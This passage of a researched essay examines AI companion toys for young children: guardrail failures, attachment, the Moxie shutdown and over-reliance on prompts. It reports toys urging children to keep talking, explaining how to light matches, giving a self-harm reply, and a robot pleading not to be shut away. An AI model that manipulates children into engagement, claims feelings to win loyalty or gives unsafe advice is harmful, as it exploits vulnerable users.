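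Unprompted commands to keep talking are better documented. Two of the three toys that PIRG could test in 2025 gave them, and Bondu's messages to a silent tester had the same purpose. Nobody has published a rate, such as unprompted commands per hundred replies, so we can't say how often a child at home would hear one. The tests suggest that a toy speaking unprompted is more likely to tell a child to stay and talk than to tell her anything that could injure her.

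### Why the guardrails give way

When PIRG's researcher asked how to light a match, the GoLabs panda, a toy meant for children, gave almost exactly the answer a chatbot should give an adult: clear steps and a warning about burns. The model had not obviously malfunctioned.

Many toys use models built for adults. In *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*, da Costa describes a March 2026 PIRG report that found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's ChatGPT technology. ChatGPT's terms require users to be at least 13. Da Costa says developers need little more than an email address and a credit card to access the major companies' models. R.J. Cross, PIRG's lead researcher, objects that AI companies "leave it up to unvetted third parties to make it safe".

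Toy makers add their own guardrails to the model's. If they instruct the model to be suitable for children, the model still has to infer what a three-year-old shouldn't hear. Filters can easily catch explicit words, but the words "plastic bag" aren't suspicious. A sentence about where a family keeps its bags is dangerous only because a young child is asking. A filter strict enough to block it would probably also block a game about going to the shops.

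Unsuitable answers become more likely as a conversation gets longer. If the maker's hidden instructions are 500 words long, they make up less than 8% of what the model reads once the conversation reaches 6,000 words. Models also tend to continue in the style of the earlier conversation, so one that has become unsuitable tends to stay that way. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

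Part of the effect arises because longer conversations give a guardrail more chances to fail. If it fails on a constant 1% of replies, the chance of at least one failure is about 10% over ten replies and 63% over a hundred. So a toy that behaves for ten minutes and fails in the second hour may have had an equally unreliable guardrail from the start. To find out whether a guardrail gets worse, testers would have to count failures early and late in many conversations. PIRG's researchers concluded that the filters in the panda and the bunny became less reliable as conversations went on, though Kumma's results in 2026 suggest that this isn't inevitable.

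Guardrails also can't help much when the toy mishears a child, as Gabbo did with the three-year-old who said "I'm sad". If a toy mishears a child who says she is hurt, it may reply with a joke.

### Adults posing as children

Nearly all of this evidence comes from adults pretending to be children. These adults speak clearly, know which subjects might cause trouble, and are trying to make the toy fail, all of which could make it look worse than it would in ordinary play. Newspapers then print the most alarming replies.

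Testing by adults can also make a toy look better than it is. Small children mumble, change the subject mid-sentence and use words of their own, which gives the software more chances to mishear. They may keep a toy for a year, while a tester keeps it for days or weeks. The youngest age on Common Sense Media's accounts was six, although makers sell these toys for children of three. Its chief executive, Jim Steyer, complained that companies had not tested the toys on children "in a realistic way", as Klein reported. His organisation's assessment doesn't provide such testing either.

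The BBC asked a family in Newport, Wales, to live with Grem and the bunny for a week. The parents knew about the reporter's exchange, so they had reason to listen carefully, but they heard nothing that worried them, according to News Made Clear's *AI toy gives unexpected self-harm response in BBC test* (2026). They were mostly disappointed, because Grem talked too much and the bunny was slow to answer. According to Ancsy's *„Nem tudok segíteni a megölésedben* (2026), the father said he certainly wouldn't buy one at present.

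A week without bad replies is some reassurance that failures aren't frequent, but it is weak evidence that rare ones don't happen. If the children heard 300 replies (an invented figure) and none was bad, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate of bad replies was below about 1%. A rate of one in a thousand would very likely go unnoticed in that week, but a child who heard 40 replies a day would hear a bad one about every 25 days. If a million children each heard 40 replies a day, a dangerous command that occurred once in a million replies would reach 40 children a day.

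Researchers could get a much better estimate from ordinary conversations. Grem and Bondu already keep transcripts, and some families might agree to share them. If one reply in a thousand were a failure, a sample of 3,000 replies would have about a 95% chance of including at least one. Researchers would also need audio for at least part of the sample, because Common Sense Media found that words were missing from the transcripts parents see.

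## Do children become attached to these devices, and does it harm them?

Researchers could use a sample of transcripts to estimate how often a toy asks a child to stay, but not how much the child minds when the toy is gone.

Psychologists use the word "attachment" more narrowly than parents do. In the theory that John Bowlby and Mary Ainsworth developed in the mid-twentieth century, a child is attached to someone if she goes to that person when frightened, protests when they leave, and explores more boldly when they are near. A child can adore a toy without doing any of these things. But many small children insist on one particular bear at bedtime, and the psychoanalyst Donald Winnicott thought that such objects helped them cope with being apart from their mothers.

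### How a bond with a talking toy could form

A child with a silent teddy decides what it thinks and whether it forgives her, so she controls the whole friendship. An AI toy generates its own replies, which can surprise her.

*What we still don't know about AI and children's relationships* (Shah and Murphy-Reuter, 2026) describes two children, aged five and six, with a talking plush toy they had named "Gremmy". They tied a bow round its ear, put it to bed among the stuffed animals and came back to it all day. Children might treat any teddy this way, but days later one of them mentioned something Gremmy had taught her. When the battery ran out, the toy told the five-year-old to find a charger, without suggesting that he ask an adult, and he began searching the house.

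*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) gives the most detailed account of how such a bond develops. It analyses 3,930 Reddit posts about companion chatbots that a language model had classified as probably written by teenagers. It traces the feeling of a two-way relationship to three properties: the chatbot answers what the user has just said, remembers earlier conversations, and seems to be somebody. Talking toys have the same three properties and are also soft to hold. Users who knew the chatbot was artificial still felt guilt and grief. People with strong feelings about a chatbot are more likely to post about it, so the posts can't show how common these feelings are.

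A small child might become attached to an AI toy in this way. A boy wakes from a dream about a wolf. His father would take a minute to arrive, but his toy answers within seconds and says it loves keeping him company. He calms down. The next night the toy asks whether the wolf came back. After a few weeks he talks to the toy first whenever he wakes, and some nights he doesn't call his father at all. A teddy bear can calm a child too, but it can't answer him, so he still has a reason to call his father.

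This becomes emotional dependence if the boy can't settle without the toy, or wants it even when his father is there. If he simply goes back to sleep sooner, the whole family may be better off.

In practice, the toys often weaken children's attachment by misunderstanding them. When the toys in Dangol and colleagues' sessions kept failing to understand, the eight children began to test and provoke them. Few children will confide for long in something that can't follow what they say. Better speech recognition may therefore produce stronger bonds, so research on the toys of 2026 could underestimate how attached children will become to later ones.

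### What the Cambridge researchers saw

Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson published the first report of Cambridge's *AI in the Early Years* project on 13 March 2026, according to *New Report Calls for AI Toy Safety Standards* (2026) by CHIA, a research centre that Gibson co-directs. The year-long project looked at children up to the age of five.

The team began with *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys*, which searched four databases and found 346 results. Only the seven studies already mentioned qualified. They covered teaching children about AI, designing toys and users' experiences. They contained little or no evidence about effects on development or mental health, so they revealed almost nothing about whether a bond with such a toy harms a young child.

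The researchers then video-recorded 14 children, aged three to five, playing with Curio's soft toy Gabbo at London children's centres. They worked with the charity Babyzone and focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the children talk.

Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and told it they loved it, and one proposed a game of hide-and-seek, according to the University of Cambridge. *A super-duper awesome pet* reports that they were also curious about what the toy could perceive and wanted other people to join in. Goodacre cautions that the affection might simply reflect a vivid imagination. Children also kiss teddies that don't talk, and the study had no group playing with one, so it can't show that Gabbo's talking caused the affection.

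When a three-year-old told the toy Gabbo "I'm sad", it misheard him as saying "you're sad" and replied that it was a happy little bot, according to Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*. The reply made sense as an answer to "you're sad", but the boy had no way of knowing about the mistake, and the researchers note that it may have suggested to him that his sadness didn't matter. A parent in the room can comfort him, but Goodacre worries that children may start telling a toy about their feelings instead of an adult, and then get comfort from neither.

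Gabbo responded poorly to pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said that it couldn't open it and changed the subject. When another child said it was time to go to sleep, Gabbo replied that it did not sleep, as Spichak recounts. With a silent teddy, a child can pretend that it opens presents and sleeps. Gabbo also mistook parents' voices for the child's, which made it hard for families to play with it together, and several children became visibly frustrated when it seemed not to be listening.

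Gibson suspects that Gabbo replied stiffly to "I love you" because its guardrails overcompensated. She doesn't think a toy should say it loves a child back. She suggests it could call the remark sweet, explain that it is a toy without feelings like the child's, and invite a hug, though she would want to test this with families first.

Most parents and educators in the study thought that AI toys could help children learn to communicate, and one parent said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." In a survey, focus groups and a workshop described in *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, early-years staff were more willing to accept the toys for language practice than for social roles such as friendship, which they judged inappropriate. One practitioner worried about a child's relationship with a toy that "they think loves them back, but doesn't".

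The researchers did not measure whether anyone's language improved, so these benefits are only expected. A related case provides a little evidence. Dana Suskind, a surgeon who studies early language, told Spichak that children who are anxious about reading find it easier with a social robot, but that they still have to learn to read in front of people.

The Cambridge team deliberately kept the study small so that they could watch each child closely. They learned how play with such a toy goes wrong, which a questionnaire would probably have missed. But 14 children are too few to estimate how often anything happens. Even if none of them had shown a particular problem, it could still affect up to about 19% of similar children, at 95% confidence.

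### A robot that begged not to go in the closet

A child who thinks her toy has feelings may believe she has duties towards it. In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) tested this with 90 American children, 30 each aged 9, 12 and 15. Only the 9-year-olds are in the usual age range for companion toys.

Each child spent 15 minutes with Robovie, a wheeled humanoid robot controlled by a hidden operator. Robovie shook hands, showed the child an aquarium and asked for help moving a ball out of its way. It complimented the child's shoes but wrongly called them orange, then apologised for seeing colours badly. After a guessing game it asked for a hug, and 94% of the children hugged it.

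Partway through the next game, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it any more. Robovie said this wasn't fair because it hadn't had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot. "But it does matter to me," Robovie said. As the experimenter led it away by the arm, Robovie said it was scared of the dark closet and pleaded not to go in. A researcher then interviewed the child for 50 minutes.

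| What children said about Robovie | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has feelings | 67% | 70% | 43% |
| It could be my friend | 83% | 87% | 60% |
| I might go to it for comfort if I were sad | 53% | 60% | 52% |
| It was wrong to put it in the closet | 57% | 70% | 37% |
| A person cannot own it | 13% | 20% | 10% |
| It should be allowed to vote for president | 53% | 27% | 20% |

No child objected to putting a broom in the closet, 98% objected to putting a person there, and the share who objected to putting Robovie there fell in between. Kahn and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which counted an objection as moral only if the child gave a reason about fairness or harm and thought the act would be wrong even in a country where people did it all the time. By that test, 31% of the children objected morally to putting Robovie in the closet, and 74% to putting a person there.

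Kahn and colleagues doubt that the children were only playing along, partly because of a dissertation by Rachel Severson, a member of their team. She asked children aged seven and ten whether they had to pretend that various things could feel or think. The children said they were pretending about a stuffed dog, but those who thought a robot dinosaur called Pleo could feel or think said they weren't pretending. If that holds for younger children, it is an important difference between a teddy and a toy that responds.

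However, Robovie had told the children minutes before the interview that it was scared and that its feelings were hurt. No comparison group saw Robovie go into the closet without protesting, so the experiment can't show how many children would have thought it had feelings if it hadn't said so. Most of the children also took Robovie's words and actions to be its own, with 81% rejecting a suggestion that somebody nearby was controlling it.

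In a way, this makes the result more relevant to toys on sale, because a company can make a toy say that it is lonely or scared with one line in its hidden instructions. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) lists the tendency to arouse protective impulses among the features that could hurt users, although it describes the links it draws between features and harms as speculative. A girl who thinks her bear will be frightened in the cupboard may keep it with her, and may feel guilty about going out to play.

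There is also a case for Robovie's pleas. Kahn and colleagues imagine an eight-year-old whose robot looks after him every day after school and does whatever he tells it. He might get used to having a servant, and he would miss the arguments through which children learn to be fair to one another. A robot that sometimes objected would avoid this, but to object as Robovie did, it would have to claim feelings it doesn't have. Kahn and colleagues see problems with both designs and offer no easy answer.

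### The end of Moxie

Moxie was a robot that Embodied, an American company, sold for $799 to help children with social and emotional skills. In December 2024, Embodied announced that it was closing because a round of funding had fallen through at the last minute, according to Gizmodo's *Moxie’s $799 Robot Companion for Children Is Going to Die*. The robots depended on servers that the company could no longer afford.

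Videos of crying children spread online. Longreads' *What Happens When a Kid’s Robot Best Friend Dies?* (2026), which introduces an article by Sara Harrison, quotes one child wailing on TikTok, "I don't want her to leave." A parent hoped that Embodied would give families "a couple days to say goodbye". In Popular Science's *I love you… goodbye*, Embodied's chief executive says that some parents offered to pay much higher subscription fees and others suggested buying the company.

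Cagiltay, Jonas and colleagues (2026) studied Embodied's public messages and owners' online reactions in *Rip Moxie*. Companies that sell social robots often plan a child's first meeting with the robot in detail, but Embodied had no organised way for a child to end the relationship. Parents had to explain the loss, deal with the technical side and comfort the child all at once.

Such a loss differs from most others a child will experience. A grandparent's death often follows an illness, and a friend who moves away can visit. *A Procedure for Classifying Attachments and Affective Social Bonds in Human-Robot Dyads* (2026) points out that when a company retires a companion, every user loses it at the same time, with no decline or gradual loss of contact beforehand. It adds that other people don't readily recognise this kind of grief. A teacher who would comfort a child whose dog had died might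 tell a child who had lost Moxie that it was only a machine.

The videos are good evidence that some children were attached to Moxie. They can't show how many, because people rarely film a child who isn't upset. *I don’t Want You to Die* (2025) states that the trauma of losing a companion is "profoundly more severe" for children than for adults, but crying on the day is weak evidence of trauma. Children also cry when a hamster dies, and few parents conclude that getting the hamster was a mistake.

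Autistic children may have had more to lose. The psychologist Marion Kern said in heise online's *Networked children's robot Moxie AI dies because company is bankrupt* that they often see robots as friends, and that it can be a serious problem for people who find contact with others difficult when such a companion fails. Embodied had recommended Moxie for children with autism or anxiety disorders, and said its clinical studies showed that the robot helped children make friends. If the company was right, those children lost a useful aid as well as a companion.

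Moxie's shutdown was less final than it first appeared, because Embodied worked on OpenMoxie, a free program meant to let owners run the robot from a home computer. This would help children whose parents are comfortable using such software. An editor's note on a repost of DeGeurin's (2024) Popular Science article compares Moxie with Jibo, an earlier home robot that a blog post cited in the note says "is dead (again)". A child could therefore lose the same friend twice if a revived robot stops working. Nobody seems to have followed up with Moxie's children a year or two later, so we don't know whether their distress lasted days or months.

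### Would a robot nanny damage a child?

Philosophers and engineers were arguing about this long before Moxie. Noel and Amanda Sharkey, two British researchers, made the case against robot childcare in "The crying shame of robot nannies" (2010). They worried most about babies and small children left in a robot's care nearly all the time. A young child needs a carer who reads her signals and responds appropriately, and the Sharkeys doubted that a robot could do this well enough for her to form a secure attachment. They also objected that a robot nanny would deceive a child into thinking it cared about her.

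The computer scientist Joanna Bryson replied in the same journal with "Why robot nannies probably won't do much psychological damage". Her view is more plausible if we consider how most families would use such a machine. Unlike Chiang's fictional Edmund, a real child with a robot usually also has parents, and perhaps siblings and a nursery. Evidence about severe neglect is of little use in predicting the effects on a child who spends half an hour with a robot while her mother cooks.

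Much of the disagreement concerns how long the child spends with the robot and what that time replaces. A boy who talks to one for 40 minutes a day spends about 243 hours a year with it. He may gain some practice in conversation if he would otherwise have watched cartoons, but if he would have chatted with his father, he loses that time with someone who loves him. *The Trojan Teddy Bear* (Rosalsky, 2026) cites an expert who sees real promise in the technology but fears this kind of crowding out. Toys can also displace talk while a parent is present. In a 2016 study of babies, the speech researcher Anna Sosa found that parents spoke less when playing with electronic toys than with books or traditional toys.

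Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about advanced AI, is much more favourable. The AI Pulse's *Robot Nannies* quotes him from the 80,000 Hours podcast, where he responded to a prediction by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, that nobody would ever want a robot to look after their children. Shulman expects future robots to be funnier than human carers and to understand the child better, since they could draw on experience with millions of other children. He says they would never abuse a child or get lazy when the parents were out. Parents could also choose the robot's aims, including how it affects their own relationship with the child.

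Shulman is describing machines far better than Gabbo, so the Cambridge findings don't refute him. His point about abuse is serious, because some human carers do hurt children, and a fair comparison has to include them. But better machines would increase the risk that a child prefers them to people, which is small with a toy that can't accept an imaginary present and greater with a witty companion that never gets tired of him.

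Shah and Murphy-Reuter explain Suskind's argument that the awkward parts of human company are useful in themselves. A child who upsets her friend has to notice, put up with the friend's anger and make peace. A robot has no hurt feelings to repair. Its makers could program it to pretend to sulk, and researchers could test whether practising with it works as well as practising with a friend.

Letting parents choose the robot's aims doesn't solve the problem either. A tired father might set the robot to keep his daughter content until seven o'clock, and it could do that by becoming the one she most wants to be with, as M3GAN did with Cady.

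### Attachment among the other risks

In May 2026 a paediatrician, a public health researcher and a computer scientist published *Risks and Consequences of Children's Use of Social AI* (Radesky, Bragg and Hiniker). It lists the risks to children and teenagers from what they call social AI, in five parts whose initials spell DOSAD. They were writing mainly about online chatbots, but most of the list also applies to a chatbot inside a toy.

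| Risk | How it could harm a child | Evidence they draw on |
|---|---|---|
| Data harvesting and privacy | A company uses what she confided to aim advertising at her, or a thief obtains it | Teenagers' disclosures to chatbots; platforms' advertising decisions |
| Overtrust | She follows bad advice because she feels close to whatever gave it | Interviews with children of 6 to 10; cases of harmful chatbot advice |
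| Sexual interactions | A chatbot grooms her or distorts her idea of sex | Research on grooming by people online |
| Attachment and manipulation | A product encourages a bond, then charges for access to it | Decades of research on people's social responses to computers |
| Dependence and compulsive use | She can't stop, and loses practice in dealing with people | Research on lonely adults who use ChatGPT |

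The last two are easy to confuse. In the first, a company exploits a child's affection, for example by putting her AI friend behind a paywall, even though she might talk to it for only ten minutes a day. In the second, she uses the product more than is good for her, and she might not even like it much. Berkane, Bischops and colleagues (2026) merged the two in *What Parents Can See* because they were so difficult to separate in Reddit posts. The combined category, attachment and dependence, was the risk mentioned most often in teenagers' forums, appearing in 19% of posts. But 27% of posts in those forums described emotional support as a benefit, compared with 5% in parents' forums. The figures from teenagers' forums are not evidence about four-year-olds.

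For younger children, Radesky and colleagues cite a 2021 study of six- to ten-year-olds and voice assistants, in which 65% of the children said that an assistant could be a friend and 48% said that one would be good to spend time with when lonely. These answers describe what the children thought possible, so they don't show that the children were lonely or had befriended an assistant.

Radesky and colleagues would allow a product to build rapport for a purpose such as tutoring, but never for its own sake. Under that rule, a reading robot could praise a child for finishing a page, but could not tell her that it had missed her all day unless the maker could explain how this helped her to read.

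### What nobody has been able to measure

Nobody has spent years following young children who use these toys, because the current kind has not been on sale long enough. Few people seem to be trying, either. Shah and Murphy-Reuter write that when the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital reviewed more than 30 reports on children and AI, only 5.26% dealt with relationships and attachment. That percentage would fit two reports out of 38.

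Comparing children who have talking toys with children who don't could mislead, because parents may buy a toy for a son who is already lonely. He would then look lonelier than other boys even if the toy had helped him. Researchers could avoid this by recruiting families who want a toy and randomly choosing which get one now and which wait two years. If 5% of the children who wait had serious trouble making friends and the toy raised this to 10%, researchers would need about 430 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, or about 575 if a quarter of the families dropped out. Some waiting families would also lose patience and buy a toy themselves.

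Emotional dependence would take much less time to study. After a child had owned a talking toy for six months, her parents could put it away for a week and note how she slept and whom she went to when she fell over. Other parents would do the same with a favourite silent toy. If the children missed the silent toys just as badly, the talking would not be the cause of their distress. If those who had lost a talking toy also took longer than the others to start going to their parents again, that would be the first direct evidence that the toy had been taking a parent's place.

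## Does being guided and guarded weaken a child's own judgement?

A toy could also do things the child would otherwise have done for herself. If a bear tells a girl what the weather is like, what comes after pyjamas and when to come down from the climbing frame, she has less reason to look out of the window, remember the routine or judge the height. She could lose that practice even if she is not emotionally dependent on the bear and everything it tells her is right.

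*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that research on adults who make decisions with AI usually counts reliance as over-reliance when the person accepted an output that was wrong. That test suits an accountant, who learned arithmetic long ago. But a five-year-old is still learning to decide things, so even a correct answer can deprive her of practice if she was about to work it out herself.

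### Help that stops and help that stays

In 1976 the psychologists David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross described how a tutor taught 30 children aged three to five to build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks. The tutor let each child do as much as possible alone and stepped in when the child got stuck. The youngest mostly needed someone to show them what to do and keep them interested. Many of the five-year-olds only wanted to check that they had it right.

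Wood, Bruner and Ross called this kind of help scaffolding. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (Saha, Yu and Wang, 2026) defines scaffolding as help that matches what a learner can almost do alone and that the helper gradually removes as the learner improves. A father teaching his daughter to button her coat might do all but the last button, then only the first, and after a month just say "start at the bottom". Velcro shoes provide help that is never removed. They get a child out of the door every morning, but they don't teach her to tie laces.

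Permanent help isn't always bad. Many adults use alarm clocks all their lives, and few people think they should learn to do without them. Such help becomes a problem when a child will need the skill without it, as she will when crossing a road.

### When an adult takes over

The most closely related experiment with preschoolers used an adult as the helper. Julia Leonard and colleagues (2021) gave four- and five-year-olds a hard puzzle. When the adult took over and solved it, children gave up sooner on a second hard task than when the adult had taught them.

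The children were the right age, and the experiment can show cause and effect, but it measured persistence only within one session. A plush bear also has no hands, so it can't finish a jigsaw for a child, but it can dictate each step ("try the blue piece, now turn it round, now push") so that the child only follows instructions. Nobody knows whether children would react to that as they do to an adult who takes over the puzzle.

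Leonard and Shachnai write in *Over-engaged parenting and science achievement in early childhood* that parents take over more when they think a child isn't learning much from a task. In experiments they published with colleagues in 2025, parents who were told that getting dressed was a chance to learn took over about half as much. Parents may be most willing to hand a device the jobs that seem to teach nothing, such as dressing and tidying up, though these jobs give a small child much of her practice in managing her own affairs.

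Research on controlling parents covers a much longer period. Nicole Perry and colleagues followed 422 children from age two to age ten and watched them play with their parents. In Medical Xpress' *Helicopter parenting may negatively affect children's emotional well-being, behavior* (2018), Perry describes parents who constantly told their child what to play with, how to play with it and how to clean up afterwards. A toy that talks a lot could easily give a child the same constant instructions.

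Children whose parents were overcontrolling when they were two managed their emotions and behaviour less well at five. At ten they reported more emotional and school problems, and their teachers rated their social skills and schoolwork lower, according to CBS News' *How "helicopter parenting" can impede a child's development*. The study's abstract, which Medical Brief reproduces, adds that self-regulation at five was still linked to outcomes at ten after the researchers allowed for how well adjusted the children already were at five. Self-regulation at five statistically explained part of the link between overcontrolling parenting at two and problems at ten.

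These are only associations. A toddler who often has tantrums may make her parents more controlling, and *Bidirectional Relationship between Positive Parenting Behavior and Children's Self-Regulation* points out that parents and children shape each other's behaviour over time. The kind of control matters too. *Pre-pandemic family resources and child self-regulation in children's internalizing problems during COVID-19* separates harsh, coercive control, which goes with poorer self-regulation, from rules that come with guidance and discussion, which can support it. A bear that says "teeth now, then we'll have time for a story" sounds more like the second kind.

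A toy bear also can't punish a child, and the child can put it away. So Perry's findings are a reason to study devices that direct a child all day, but a poor basis for predicting the effects of a few bedtime reminders.

### AI tutors and pupils who skip to the answer

Experiments on AI tutoring use an actual machine, but they mostly test older pupils. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, tested nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school. Some practised mathematics with a plain chatbot based on GPT-4, some used a version that had teachers' hints and instructions not to give away the answer, and the rest had no AI. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

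In practice, pupils using the plain chatbot scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and those using the hinting version scored 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had practised with the plain chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI, while those who had practised with the hinting version scored about the same. Suppose the pupils without AI scored 40 out of 100 both times. The plain chatbot's users would then have scored 59 in practice and 33 in the exam, and the hinting version's users would have scored 91 in practice and about 40 in the exam.

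Judging only by the practice sessions, both chatbots seemed to teach pupils a great deal. Pupils who had used the plain one didn't think they had learned less. Similarly, a parent who sees a child get through the morning easily with a talking bear may learn little about what the child can do without it. But the Turkish pupils were teenagers learning mathematics over a few sessions, so the exam result itself may not apply to a six-year-old packing her bag.

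Pupils can misuse hints meant to help them work out answers themselves. Education Week (2011) describes trials by Roll of a computer tutor for American pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades. Without coaching, 70% of their clicks on the help button were attempts to skip straight to the final answer. When the program gave them feedback on how they used hints, that share fell to 48%.

Step-by-step help can also discourage weaker pupils. Myung, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *When Scaffolding Breaks*, studied 157 South Korean eighth-graders who used an AI writing assistant in English lessons for six weeks. At their teacher's request, the assistant gave hints instead of finished sentences. The pupils got better at composing grammatical sentences, but the weaker ones lost motivation and came to rely on the assistant more. Stronger pupils mainly asked it for vocabulary, while weaker ones tried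 to get it to produce whole sentences. Each hint also gave struggling pupils more to read in a 45-minute lesson.

The assistant made it harder for the teacher to see who was struggling, because everyone's work looked better. Pupils who were already reluctant to speak up asked the teacher even less. Myung and colleagues had no comparison class without the assistant and analysed only 15 pupils' conversations in detail, so their account of growing reliance is plausible but not firmly established.

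The most encouraging result is that a device can apparently teach a child to use it better. Children can misuse a tutor by asking for help constantly or by never asking. *Shaping productive help-seeking behavior during robot-child tutoring interactions* (Ramachandran, Litoiu and Scassellati, 2016) studied 29 children who worked on fractions with a social robot over four sessions. For one group, the robot responded to these habits and tried to correct them. That group's bad habits declined more than the other group's, and their test scores rose more. The study was small, though, and the result may not apply to the younger children who want companion toys, most of whom would find fractions hard.

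Saha and colleagues reviewed 100 studies of AI and young people, published between 2019 and 2026, and reported that step-by-step help increased reliance among weaker students. That finding comes from Myung's study, so it isn't independent confirmation. The review found several designs that reduce help as the learner improves, but nobody had tested whether any of them made students less reliant on AI over time. None of the 100 studies followed young people long enough to measure lasting effects on their development.

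### The case for guidance

Some help from machines improves young children's learning. Ying Xu and colleagues randomly assigned 117 children aged three to six to hear a story from either an adult or a conversational program. With some children, the adult or program also stopped to ask questions about the story and respond to the answers. The questions improved comprehension about as much when the program asked them as when an adult did. They also led children to talk more about the story and less about other things.

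In another of Xu's studies, the children spoke more clearly to the program but said more to the adult, using more varied words. Perhaps they had learned that short answers worked best with the program.

Xu's reading partner guides a child a great deal, but it asks her why a character is sad and leaves her to think about it, whereas the Turkish pupils' plain chatbot did the thinking for them. This difference probably matters more than how often a device speaks. Xu's experiments don't show whether children later ask themselves such questions when they look at a book alone, which would be the best sign that they had learned to do this without the device.

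Reminders could also build independence by getting a child to repeat something until it becomes a habit. In a 2010 study by Phillippa Lally and colleagues, adults who repeated a simple daily action took a median of 66 days to make it close to automatic, though the time varied widely between people. If a companion bear gets a boy to brush his teeth after putting on his pyjamas for two months, putting them on may become enough of a cue that he no longer needs the bear to remind him.

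To brush his teeth at bedtime without being told, a child needs to notice a cue, such as having his pyjamas on. In a 2015 study of adults, Katarzyna Stawarz, Anna Cox and Ann Blandford found that phone reminders helped people repeat a new action but hindered it from becoming automatic. Linking the action to an event in the day worked better. A bear that says "You've got your pyjamas on, so what's next?" may therefore build a stronger habit than one that calls out "Teeth!" at seven o'clock. However, the adults in the study had chosen their own habits, and few four-year-olds choose to take up tooth-brushing.

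Saha and colleagues report a concern that automated praise and rewards could lead children to behave well for the system instead of for reasons of their own. A 1973 experiment with preschoolers supports a similar concern. Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett promised certificates to some children who liked drawing. A week or two later, those children spent about half as much of their free time drawing as children who had not expected a reward. A bear that praises every picture might therefore do more harm than one that praises toothbrushing, because few children love brushing their teeth to begin with and so have less interest to lose.

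### Learning what is dangerous

Practice at judging danger can hurt, so the case for a guard is much stronger here. But children do seem to need the practice.

The psychologist Karen Adolph had babies crawl and later walk down slopes of varying steepness, with an experimenter beside them to catch anyone who fell. New crawlers plunged down slopes far too steep for them. After weeks of crawling they judged the slopes well, but when they began to walk, they made the same mistakes again. They had learned what their bodies could manage while crawling, rather than a general rule that steep slopes are dangerous.

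In later work with Catherine Tamis-LeMonda, Adolph had mothers encourage or discourage 18-month-olds at the top of a slope. The toddlers mostly ignored their mothers when the slope was clearly safe or clearly dangerous, and took the advice when they were unsure. These toddlers were younger than most children who own talking toys, and small children are often much worse at judging roads than slopes. Still, the experiment shows how a child can combine their own judgement with somebody else's guidance.

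Adolph's experimenter let the babies try and caught them if they fell, but a talking bear can't catch a child, so it has to warn. If it warns a girl climbing a tree about 20 branches when only one would have broken, she learns very little about branches. She may obey every warning and never find out which branches hold, or she may stop listening before she reaches the bad one. Warning her only about the rotten branch would interfere less and help her more, but the bear would have to be able to recognise it.

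A child should not have to learn about bleach or traffic by trial and error, even if the practice might improve her judgement. A device should guard her against such hazards until an adult is satisfied that she can manage them. If she is climbing a low wall and a fall would do little harm, she will probably learn more from falling than from being guarded.

### One bedtime routine, two bears

Imagine two five-year-olds who each have a bear that helps with the same four jobs: toilet, pyjamas, teeth and choosing a book.

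| | Maya's bear | Tom's bear |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | Names each job in turn | Names each job in turn |
| Week 4 | Names each job in turn | Asks "What's next?" and waits |
| Week 8 | Names each job in turn | Speaks only if Tom has stalled for five minutes |
| Week 12 | Names each job in turn | Stays silent |

Every night for three months, both children are in bed at half past seven with clean teeth. Maya's evenings run, if anything, more smoothly, because Tom sometimes stops on the landing to think. Then the batteries in both devices die. Tom will probably get through the routine. Maya might too, because she has done the same jobs in the same order about 80 times and may have learned them despite the help. Or she might sit on her bed and wait for the bear to speak. Her parents can't know beforehand, because she has never had a chance to show them.

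Maya's bear can't tell either. To find out whether a child needs a prompt, a device has to leave it out and check whether she does the job anyway. Suppose it stops prompting once she has done the job unprompted three times in a row. A child who remembers only half the time has a one in eight chance of passing on her first three tries, and would lose help she still needs. Requiring five in a row cuts that chance to about 3%. But a child who remembers 90% of the time would then pass on her first five tries only 59% of the time, so many children would keep getting prompts they had outgrown. For toothbrushing, it seems better to require three in a row and quickly restore the prompt if she forgets, because a missed night does little harm.

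The bear also needs a way to check whether she has done the job. If it has only a microphone, it must ask her, and some five-year-olds will say they have brushed their teeth when they haven't.

Some children might do better with a bear like Maya's for years. A boy with serious attention difficulties may need prompts long after his classmates have stopped needing them, and removing the prompts on schedule would only bring back the arguments. His parents could reasonably treat the bear as a long-term aid, like a pair of glasses.

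### The experiment that would settle it

Researchers could test this by giving families identical bears and randomly setting some to keep prompting and others to prompt less over time. A third group would use a picture chart, since many parents already do and it costs almost nothing. After six months, the researchers would remove the bears and charts for two weeks and have parents record which jobs their children did without being told.

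Those two weeks are essential, because measuring only how well children did with their bears would repeat the mistake of judging the Turkish pupils by their practice scores.

If Maya's group did an average of 2.8 of the four jobs unprompted and Tom's did 3.2, with a typical spread of one job, the researchers would need about 100 children in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To allow for a quarter of the families dropping out, the researchers would have to recruit about 130 children per group.

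Brushing teeth out of habit doesn't show good judgement, so the researchers should also test the children on things no bear has prompted them about. They could ask the children to pack for a trip to the beach, or give them a hard puzzle and time how long they keep trying. To test the children's sense of danger safely, the researchers could borrow a method from the psychologist Jodie Plumert, who in the 1990s asked six- and eight-year-olds whether they could reach or step far enough to do something before letting them try. Many overestimated their abilities.

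If constantly prompted children did worse at bedtime but just as well on the trip, the puzzle and the reaching, the bear would have weakened only one routine, which a parent could probably restore in a few weeks. Worse results on all four tasks would be much more serious, especially if the gap remained when the researchers tested the children again a year later.

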